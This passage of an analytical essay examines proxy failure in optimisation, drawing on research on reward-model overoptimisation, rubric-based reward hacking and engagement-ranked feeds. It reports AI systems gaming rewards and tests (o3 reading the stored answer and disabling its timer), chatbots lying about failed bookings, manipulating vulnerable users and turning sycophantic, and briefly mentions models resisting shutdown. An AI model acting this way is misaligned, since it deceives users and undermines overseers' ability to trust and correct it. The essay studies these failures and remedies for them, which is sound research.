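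These studies could also include only work that somebody had measured, so their "unmeasured" work was really just unrewarded. Doran and colleagues began with 428 possible indicators and rejected those they couldn't measure from practices' electronic records. Teachers and doctors may protect work that leaves a record, since a colleague or an inspector could notice if it stopped. Work that nobody can measure, like beauty in Neth's example, may have fared worse. Researchers could not tell from the British records, for instance, whether doctors spent less of each appointment listening because prompts about rewarded tasks kept appearing on their screens.

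## What happens to omitted features when AI systems are trained on proxies?

A language model in training resembles the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model more closely than a teacher or doctor does. Teachers and doctors also value other things, such as their free time, while training changes the language model in whatever way raises its score. But training starts from a model that already answers questions normally, and developers stop after a limited number of steps. So for each experiment we can ask whether a feature that the proxy omits fell, whether it came near its minimum, and whether true utility ended below its starting level.

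### A reward model in place of people

Chatbot developers can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model on those choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the reward model is its proxy.

Tracking true utility during training would require people to keep rating answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n*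 sampling produces *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. Gao and colleagues describe the curves with two formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system's answers have moved from those of the original model, and set the original model's gold score to 0. The gold score is then about

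- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-n, and
- *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on things like the size of the proxy model.

We can use these formulas to work out when true utility would fall below its starting level, which is a gold score of 0. With best-of-n, the gold score returns to 0 at four times the divergence at which it peaked. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so if the gold score peaked at the best of 1,000 answers, it would return to 0 only when the system chose the best of about 50 billion. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. But divergence here grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so this would take only about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak. A developer who trains past the peak loses some of the gain,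 and could lose all of it by training for three times as many steps as the peak took, if the formula still holds that far out.

Neth cites these curves as a more realistic case of the pattern in his happiness and beauty example. The shape is the same, but the gold score is a single number for overall quality, so we can't tell from the curve which features fell or whether any was near its minimum. The cause may also differ. In Neth's example, someone left beauty out of the list of features, whereas a learned reward model has no such list. It makes errors, and optimisation finds answers that benefit from them. Gao and colleagues point out that, since the gold score fell, these errors can't have been both independent and normally distributed.

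The effect can also occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits those methods well.

### What newer experiments have added

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, to study how much improvement a given amount of comparison data can support. They found that the gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation they measured.

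Because logarithms grow slowly, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the supportable gain by only about 41%, and ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Moving further from the original model than the data justifies brings no more improvement and risks doing harm. The rule describes how much a proxy can help, but not how steeply true utility falls when someone pushes the proxy too far.

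An omitted feature may not fall at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, warns that not every imperfect proxy produces the rise and fall. A proxy that always scores answers one point too high is inaccurate, but it ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no damage. The review also describes an experiment by Wahi, published the same year, in which changing a system's prompt raised its score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected vocabulary. Its precision at finding defects, which was the purpose of the exercise, did not improve, but the review doesn't report that it fell.

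The closest thing in current AI training to a subset proxy is a *rubric*, a checklist for marking answers to questions that have no single right answer. Another AI model, the grader, ticks off the criteria that an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak grader or a strong one, and checked the results with a panel of three leading AI models.

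The weak grader gave ticks too easily. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned ticks early in training and 65% at the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then declined, but at step 450 it still had three quarters of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

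But HealthBench also marks answers against checklists. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong AI judges to rate the answers without any checklist, the judges preferred the original model to the trained one, even where the grader had been strong. These are the differences on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality of the answers | Trained model compared with original |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
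| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

This is the best evidence so far of the pattern in Neth's argument. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and completeness rose. Conciseness fell sharply, perhaps because longer answers can meet more of the criteria, and overall quality ended below its starting level. Factual correctness may have suffered because the longer answers made more claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlations to support that explanation. Another limitation is that their judges were AI models, whose ratings have their own biases.

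Conciseness need not keep falling. The reward cannot exceed 1, so once an answer has met every item on the checklist, another paragraph adds nothing to the reward. The full tank of petrol in an earlier section is a similar case.

### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can also collect free feedback from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such feedback might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and had other AI models play the users. The conversations covered therapy, booking a trip, advice about a risky action, and politics.

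In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot lied about having made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

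Honesty fell here because admitting the error directly lowers the user's approval. Training can therefore remove honesty even when nothing is scarce. The reason given in Theorem 1 doesn't apply, since admitting the error takes hardly any resources.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to influence. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their personality and gave them harmful advice, while it treated the others normally. If good advice counts as 1 and the worst possible advice as 0, giving 2% of users the worst advice lowers the average only from 1 to 0.98. A feature can therefore be at its minimum for some people while the average barely moves, much as Ben's well-being fell to 0 while the total rose. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling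 people what they want to hear.

The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. So the experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how common it would be among real users.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

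This resembles a proxy with the wrong weights more than one with a missing feature, since the main signal was still there. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it increased. The company did conclude that the new model was worse than the one it replaced, and began withdrawing the update within days.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI relied on those good results and released the model. Its required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

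### Ranking by engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagined a website that switches from a chronological feed to one that maximises engagement and revenue. Twitter offered both kinds of feed, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared them in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

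The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweeting or lingering, not by what users *said* they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the proxy had gone up. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
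|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed. Stated preference fell only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, a standard deviation cannot be larger than 1, so the fall was at most 0.18 out of a possible 2 points, which left stated preference far from its minimum. It may have held up because people often engage with things they want to see.

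Other features did worse. The algorithm chose tweets that were more hostile towards the other political side than those in the chronological feed, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Someone who cares a lot about this could reasonably think the chronological feed was better overall, but Milli and colleagues did not combine the features into one measure of true utility.

They also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Stated preference is also a proxy, and here it left out contact with people who disagree.

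The study compares two feeds at one moment. People who write tweets had already had years to learn what the algorithm favours, so the chronological feed may have contained many angry tweets that nobody would have written without the algorithm. In that case, the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Software written by an AI system is usually judged by an automatic test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks scored this way and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task asked for a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring program had already worked out the correct answer to check o3's, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in memory, returned it, and disabled the timing mechanism.

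The omitted feature is whether the program does the calculation. It was at its minimum here because the program did none of the calculation, so the user got a high score but no useful result. Whether that is worse than the status quo depends on whether the user notices. METR thought most of the cheating it saw was easy to spot, and a user who spots it mainly loses time.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a smaller collection of AI research problems. Cheating may have been easier to think of on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, and the tasks there may also have been harder.

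When o3 was asked ten times whether its plan for the calculation task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so the cheating was not due to confusion about what the user wanted. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

o3 earned no reward from METR's scores. METR infers that the model had learned to cheat in earlier training, where similar tricks raised its reward. So the tests reveal a habit that training left behind, not the training itself.

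Models other than o3 also behaved this way. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks built to measure cheating, found explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) wrote that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. His overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it is better read as a guide to other people's evidence than as an independent measurement.

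### Does a fall mean that the feature is heading for its minimum?

A drop in an omitted feature's score does not prove that the feature will fall to its minimum. Suppose the conciseness of a chatbot's answers drops from 5 to 4 during training, on a scale where the lowest score is 1. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether conciseness will level off at, say, 3.8 because even longer answers earn no more reward, or keep falling to 1.

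To find out whether optimising a proxy drives an omitted feature to its minimum, researchers would have to measure that feature at many strengths of optimisation, know its lowest possible value, and continue well past the point where a sensible developer would stop. None of these studies does all of that. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation widely but tracked only overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate separate features, but only for the original model and the trained one. Extending a fitted curve doesn't solve the problem either, because under both of Gao and colleagues' formulas the gold score falls without limit, which is impossible if there is a worst answer the system could give.

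The cheating in METR's tests did push an omitted feature to its minimum, but that feature has hardly any middle ground, since a program either does the calculation or looks up the answer. Features such as conciseness come in degrees, so we can infer little from the cheating about what would happen to them.

Training can also damage a skill by accident, even when the damage doesn't increase the reward. Such a fall would still be bad, but it wouldn't be evidence for the mechanism in Theorem 1, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to continue.

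However, features that stay well above their minimum are not evidence against the theorem, because developers deliberately stop optimisation long before it reaches its end state.

### What limits the drift in practice

The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The original model answers reasonably concisely and honestly because it learned from people's writing, so staying near it protects many features that nobody wrote into the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty worked no better than stopping early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their particular settings.

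The proxy's score is a poor guide to when to stop training early. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, that score was still at or near its highest when training ended, long after the panel's score had stopped improving. They propose a cheaper signal than the panel. They show the model the checklist, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the best panel score. But the panel also used the checklist, so the signal doesn't indicate when features the checklist leaves out are getting worse.

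*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models can be safer than using one. An answer that exploits a mistake in one model may get a low score from the others. Using several models doesn't help with a mistake they all share, and shared mistakes are likely if the models were all trained on the same people's choices.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduces the damage with each round, although the benefit levels off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was the most reliable approach, but it reduced flexibility somewhat.

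Another option is to change the objective. With a weighted checklist, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by passing others, so the criteria are substitutes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into sets that an answer must satisfy together, which makes them complements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the checklist but ignores a random selection of its criteria during training, so that no fixed set is worth targeting. Williams and colleagues tried removing conversations that an AI judge rated as harmful. This helped somewhat, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed.

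The same thing can happen when developers correct a single feature. Reward models tend to score long answers higher, so in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small language model. They subtracted 4 points for every extra 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one version and 8 points in another. The answers became shorter, but the model also began to express more confidence than it should and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

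Lamparth and colleagues also trained the model without the length penalty, and its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty had caused the loss. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the loss, because length improved and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing faults of this kind from rewards, and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the fault had gone rather than moved to another feature. They recommend testing the answers a model gives after training on the corrected reward, and measuring several features besides the one the correction targeted.

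## Does it follow that proxies should not be maximised?

The conclusion of the three-line argument is that *maximising* a proxy, which means going all the way to the end state, is bad. A developer who stops training a chatbot at the right moment has used a proxy without maximising it, and may have a much better chatbot as a result.

In the happiness and beauty example, true utility rises from 6 at (3, 3) to 6.58 at (3.58, 3). It falls to 4.25 only if optimisation continues until no beauty is left. Someone who stopped at 6.58 would have gained from a proxy that ignores beauty. Neth accepts that proxies can improve things in the short run, and writes that using them might be fine "if you don't optimize too hard".

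He also gives two reasons to worry more about AI systems than about people. Developers optimise AI systems heavily during training, and will probably do so even more as computing power grows. And a system that people use all over the world can do more harm than one person with the same bad objective. These are good reasons to take the end state seriously, but they don't show that every step towards it is harmful.

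### Compared with what?

Whether to maximise a proxy also depends on what else we could do. Neth defines two losses, which compare the end state with different alternatives:

- The **ideal loss** is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the end state.
- The **actual loss** is the true utility of the status quo minus the true utility of the end state.

In the happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is 6.644 − 4.248, or about 2.40, wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2). The actual loss cannot exceed the ideal loss. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive.

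These definitions assume that the proxy has a single highest state. If the proxy counts happiness only up to 2, optimisation could end at (2, 0), at the best feasible state, or at many states in between, so the ideal loss could be anything from 0 to 4.64. Neth suggests using the worst case, or giving each possible path a probability.

### Paying to find out what matters

To maximise true utility, people must first discover what matters and then measure it. Neth subtracts the utility lost to this work from the true utility of the best state, so maximising true utility beats maximising the proxy if that amount is less than the ideal loss. The table also includes the option of doing nothing, which is worth 6 when starting at (3, 3) and 4 when starting at (2, 2). Maximising the proxy is worth 4.25 from either start.

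| Cost of finding and measuring true utility | Value of maximising it, after the cost | Best choice at (3, 3) | Best choice at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.14 | maximise true utility | maximise true utility |
| 1.5 | 5.14 | do nothing | maximise true utility |
| 3 | 3.64 | do nothing | maximise the proxy |

So maximising the proxy is the best option when the cost is above the ideal loss and the actual loss is negative. It is never the best option starting from (3, 3), however high the cost of true utility.

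Measuring beauty could instead use up some of the 20 units of resources. Even if it used 11, the remaining 9 would be enough for (2.17, 2.17), with a true utility of 4.34. People could therefore use more than half of their resources on measurement and still do slightly better than by maximising happiness.

This calculation has two difficulties. First, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, but weighing a loss against the resources needed to avoid it requires us to say how much better one state is than another. Second, people deciding whether to find out true utility can't calculate the ideal loss, because they would need to know true utility already. They have to guess, like someone deciding whether to pay for a survey before buying a house.

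The table also leaves out the option of using the proxy for a while and then stopping, which requires someone to know when to stop. Starting from (3, 3), stopping at (3.58, 3) gives a utility of 6.58 without measuring beauty, so finding true utility would be worthwhile only if doing so used up less than 0.06 of utility.

### A dilemma for decision theory

According to decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but they still have to choose which one. Neth calls a utility function *broad* if it depends on many features of the world and *narrow* if it depends on only a few, such as money. A broad function might capture everything people care about, but nobody can write it down. Maximising a narrow function, which people can write down, eventually leads to proxy failure. Neth therefore asks how we can ever apply decision theory.

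He compares this with an old problem about induction. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel built formal systems for reasoning from evidence, and in 1946 Nelson Goodman objected that the systems could not be applied until someone chose the basic concepts. They work well with ordinary concepts such as "green", but give absurd predictions with an artificial one such as "grue", which covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise. Decision theory likewise has impressive mathematics but no instructions about what to put into it.

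People can sometimes escape the dilemma by comparing options directly. They can judge that (3, 3) is better than (4.25, 0) without writing down a utility function, and the staff of a department can compare two plans for next year by considering each as a whole. But they could not compare a million plans this way, or hand the job to a computer, so the dilemma is hardest to escape when people delegate a choice or have too many options to consider.

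People could also escape it if they found a narrow function that was safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. According to Cross and colleagues, the paper found that essentially no unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward exist in a standard model of decisions made over time.

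But a proxy can fail this test and still lead to the best state. Take the budget *x* + *y* ≤ 5 with true utility *x* + 2*y* and *y* as the proxy. Moving from (3, 0) to (0, 1) raises the proxy and lowers true utility from 3 to 2, so the proxy is hackable. Yet maximising it leads to (0, 5), the best feasible state. The scarcity of unhackable proxies means we can't trust every increase in a proxy, but it doesn't show that maximising most proxies ends badly.

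### Is it enough to be consistent?

Some decision theorists would object to Neth that people start with preferences, not with a function. If their preferences satisfy the axioms, such as transitivity, they already act as if they were maximising a utility function, so they never have to construct a proxy.

Neth answers that the axioms hardly restrict the utility function. Someone who ranks states by happiness alone is consistent and will still give up all the beauty. An AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. We could also require the system to learn our preferences, but under suitable assumptions that is equivalent to learning our utility function, so it is no easier.

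The axioms are more useful to a person who already cares about the right things. If she prefers (3, 3) to (4, 2) and (4, 2) to (4.25, 0), then by transitivity she should prefer (3, 3) to (4.25, 0). Transitivity helps her apply her values, but she can't use it to pass them on to anyone else.

### GDP, cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism

Neth applies the dilemma to policies that aim only at raising gross domestic product, to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's effects in money, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He thinks all three use metrics that are proxies, so maximising them risks proxy failure. He concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, which choose actions by maximising a measure of their outcomes, are often self-defeating in the long run.

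The objection to maximising a proxy is that it makes outcomes worse. A consequentialist can agree and choose actions in some other way, so the objection is not an argument against consequentialism as a theory of what makes actions right.

A defender of these methods can reply that hardly anyone uses them as the model assumes. A government that wants growth but also limits pollution and working hours isn't maximising GDP alone. A ministry that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges is far from driving everything the analysis omits to a minimum. Donors who refuse to compare charities by numbers will choose in some other way, perhaps by how moving the photograph in each appeal is, which is also a proxy and probably a worse one.

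I would give most weight to the last reply if the alternative really is that bad, but the point about scale needs care. Suppose the world is at its best feasible state, with 10 units of resources for happiness and 10 for beauty. Nine donors each control one of the units for beauty, and each judges only by happiness. When the first donor moves a unit to happiness, true utility falls by less than 0.02. When the ninth does, it falls by a further 0.92, and no beauty is left. One donor's unit therefore makes little difference only while few others follow the same metric.

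### When the measure replaces the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a different complaint about metrics in *Value Capture* (2024). Nguyen describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

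*Value capture* happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Nguyen's examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates and school rankings. Such measures have an advantage because their clarity makes them easy to use in private thought and to defend in public.

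Neth thinks his results explain why value capture is often bad, because people who maximise a simple version of their values end up with less of what they cared about. Nguyen also thinks people should keep working out what their values are in the light of their own experience, whereas in value capture they leave this work to somebody else and take their values "off the rack". That would be a loss even if the step counters had made the two friends healthier and happier.

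Neth's model also assumes that true utility stays fixed, whereas value capture changes what the person wants. This matters because someone has to notice that a proxy is failing. A dean who still cares about good research may see that the papers are getting worse, but will see nothing wrong after coming to care only about the number of papers.

Letting the people affected choose the measure might help. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) reports a growing consensus among philosophers that measures of value-laden concepts can be successful and legitimate if the choices behind them match those people's values. Ohnesorge argues, however, that supporters of this view have not defended its basic premise. Even a measure everyone agreed on could omit something none of them knew how to measure.

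### Holding the omitted features constant

If the harm comes from taking resources away from omitted features, an obvious remedy is to forbid doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must keep every omitted feature at its starting level. They define its proxy as true utility with those features fixed at their starting levels. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot may reach, so raising one raises the other.

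From (3, 3), the robot keeps beauty at 3 and raises happiness to 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. From (2, 2), it raises happiness to 4, for a true utility of 6. But if the world starts at (4, 2), which uses the whole budget, the robot can do nothing, so the remedy prevents new damage but doesn't undo an existing imbalance.

It is also hard for the designers, who can't check that a feature stays constant if they can't measure it or even list it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call this a difficult problem.

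The rule can be undesirable even where it is practical. In the NeurIPS reviewer's example, the robot would have to keep cutting back a growing tree. After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer still thought this was the proposal's main fault. A better rule might compare the world with what it would have been if the robot did not exist, as in a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite. The robot could then let the tree grow, but it would need to predict how every unmeasured feature would have changed without it.

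### Switching to what matters most now

Another remedy lets the omitted features change but keeps replacing the proxy. It chooses each new proxy by comparing the features' sensitivities, where a feature's sensitivity is the gain in true utility per unit of resources (∂*u*/∂*s*ᵢ ÷ ∂*c*/∂*s*ᵢ). At (4, 2), the sensitivity is about 0.09 for happiness and 0.36 for beauty. A small amount of extra resources therefore raises true utility four times as much if it goes to beauty rather than happiness, so the proxy should be beauty.

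Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any state near the starting state with a higher proxy value also has a higher true utility if two conditions hold. The first is that the proxy covers the features with the highest sensitivities. The second is that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from other features only to spend them on those in the proxy. Under these conditions, each unit of resources moves to where it does more good.

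A robot that maximises beauty from (4, 2) passes through the best state, (3.32, 3.32), and continues to (0, 4.25), where there is no happiness. To keep it near the best state, people must change the proxy or stop the robot in time. They can do this only if the robot moves slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere when they step in.

Efficiency matters too, because a wasteful robot could destroy a vast amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people have to plan for the worst such robot, the best they can do is switch it off immediately.

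Their strongest result combines switching with holding features constant. In each round, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive features, and the robot leaves the rest alone. If true utility and cost are smooth, with no increasing returns, this converges to the best feasible state. Here is how it could go for the recommendation website, where the lowest feature is always the most sensitive:

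| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy in the table covers only half of what matters, yet the website ends at the best attainable state.

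The NeurIPS reviewer objected that choosing these proxies requires knowing true utility, and designers who knew it could use it as the objective. People are often unaware of the features that matter most to them, and they would also need to know the cost function. Neth agrees and adds that it isn't clear why we would use a proxy if we could measure every feature.

I think this objection is slightly too strong. A dean may be sure that the next hour is better spent improving papers than writing more of them, without being able to give a formula for research success. The dean needs to know which features matter most at the moment, which is much less than knowing the whole function. But the remedy can't help with a feature nobody can measure. At (4, 2) the right proxy is beauty, but in this example people chose happiness because they couldn't measure beauty.

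Neth still thinks it is right to change proxies as their faults appear. When an AI system beats a benchmark (a standard test), sceptics often say the test didn't measure what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. He thinks moving them is often reasonable, since a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence. That seems right if the sceptics can say what the old test missed, but choosing a new test only because AI systems fail it doesn't improve the proxy.

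### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They build the best proxy they can and optimise it until true utility starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and begin again.

From (3, 3), this could stop the optimisation at 6.58. From (4, 2), maximising happiness lowers true utility immediately, so they would stop at once and look for another proxy. They may never reach the best state, and if true utility falls before it rises, they will stop too early.

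The bigger difficulty is noticing that true utility has fallen. If people notice only after beauty has dropped from 3 to 1, true utility is already 5.17, well below the 6 they started with. They may also misjudge the cause. A natural disaster could lower true utility even though maximising the proxy was helping, or a lucky year could hide the harm from maximising it.

Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may make it hard to abandon a target. For an AI system, the strategy also requires that people can switch the system off. He mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this behaviour is role-play. Still, he argues that making sure we can switch a system off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.

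### Using several proxies at once

People can also use several measures and insist on doing well on all of them. Neth mentions this option for machine learning and for economic policy, where a government could follow a range of indicators as well as GDP.

If the recommendation website tracks revenue, engagement quality and diversity separately and maximises whichever is lowest, it can't sacrifice one of them for the others, and all three end at 5.77. But well-being, which none of the measures covers, still falls to 0, and true utility ends at 17.3, the same as with a single proxy that adds the three together.

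### Choosing a good option instead of the best

The remaining remedy changes how the system chooses. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top 10%, say, in proportion to how common they are. Picking from the top 100% imitates people, and the smaller the share, the closer this is to maximising.

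Suppose the world is at (3, 3). Of people's plans, 999 in 1,000 keep beauty at 3 and put between 0 and 4 more units of resources into happiness, with every amount equally likely. The other one in 1,000 gives up all the beauty and so has the highest happiness.

| Share of plans the quantilizer picks from | Chance of the plan without beauty | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 6.31 |
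| 10% | 1% | 6.54 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.35 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 4.25 |

Choosing from the top 10% works best here because it gets most of the benefit of raising happiness with only a small risk of losing the beauty.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of work Taylor did there, explains the guarantee behind this. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. This is because narrowing the choice to a tenth of the plans makes any one plan at most ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with apples. If a large heap contains a single rotten one, a random choice is very likely safe, whereas a process that optimises as hard as possible might select only bad ones.

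The guarantee depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into the proxy and an unstated remainder. If the remainder can only make performance worse than the proxy suggests, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee of any strategy. If the remainder can improve performance without limit but worsen it only by a limited amount, either imitating people or maximising the proxy offers a better guarantee. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only imitation offers a guarantee.

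Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer environments, using records of people playing. One was a simulated hopping robot whose proxy was how far it leaned forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three environments, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

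Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of three stages, a sequence of actions could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it would be for people. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If half of people's plans gave up all the beauty, a quantilizer that picked from the top 10% would give it up every time.

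Cross and colleagues nevertheless see quantilizers as one possible way forward, because they found that harmful proxies can pass very strict tests before deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, argues that optimising less strongly restricts all of a system's planning, good and bad, and so loses too much performance to be worthwhile. As an alternative, it describes limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, which can prevent cheating that takes several steps to succeed.

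How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. In the table, picking from the top 10% gives an average of 6.54, compared with 6.58 for the best plan people would consider. But a quantilizer can't choose a plan that has no chance of appearing in its base distribution. Quantilizing would therefore be a reasonable way to run a recommendation website, where people already know many acceptable rankings, but a poor way to look for a cure that nobody has thought of.
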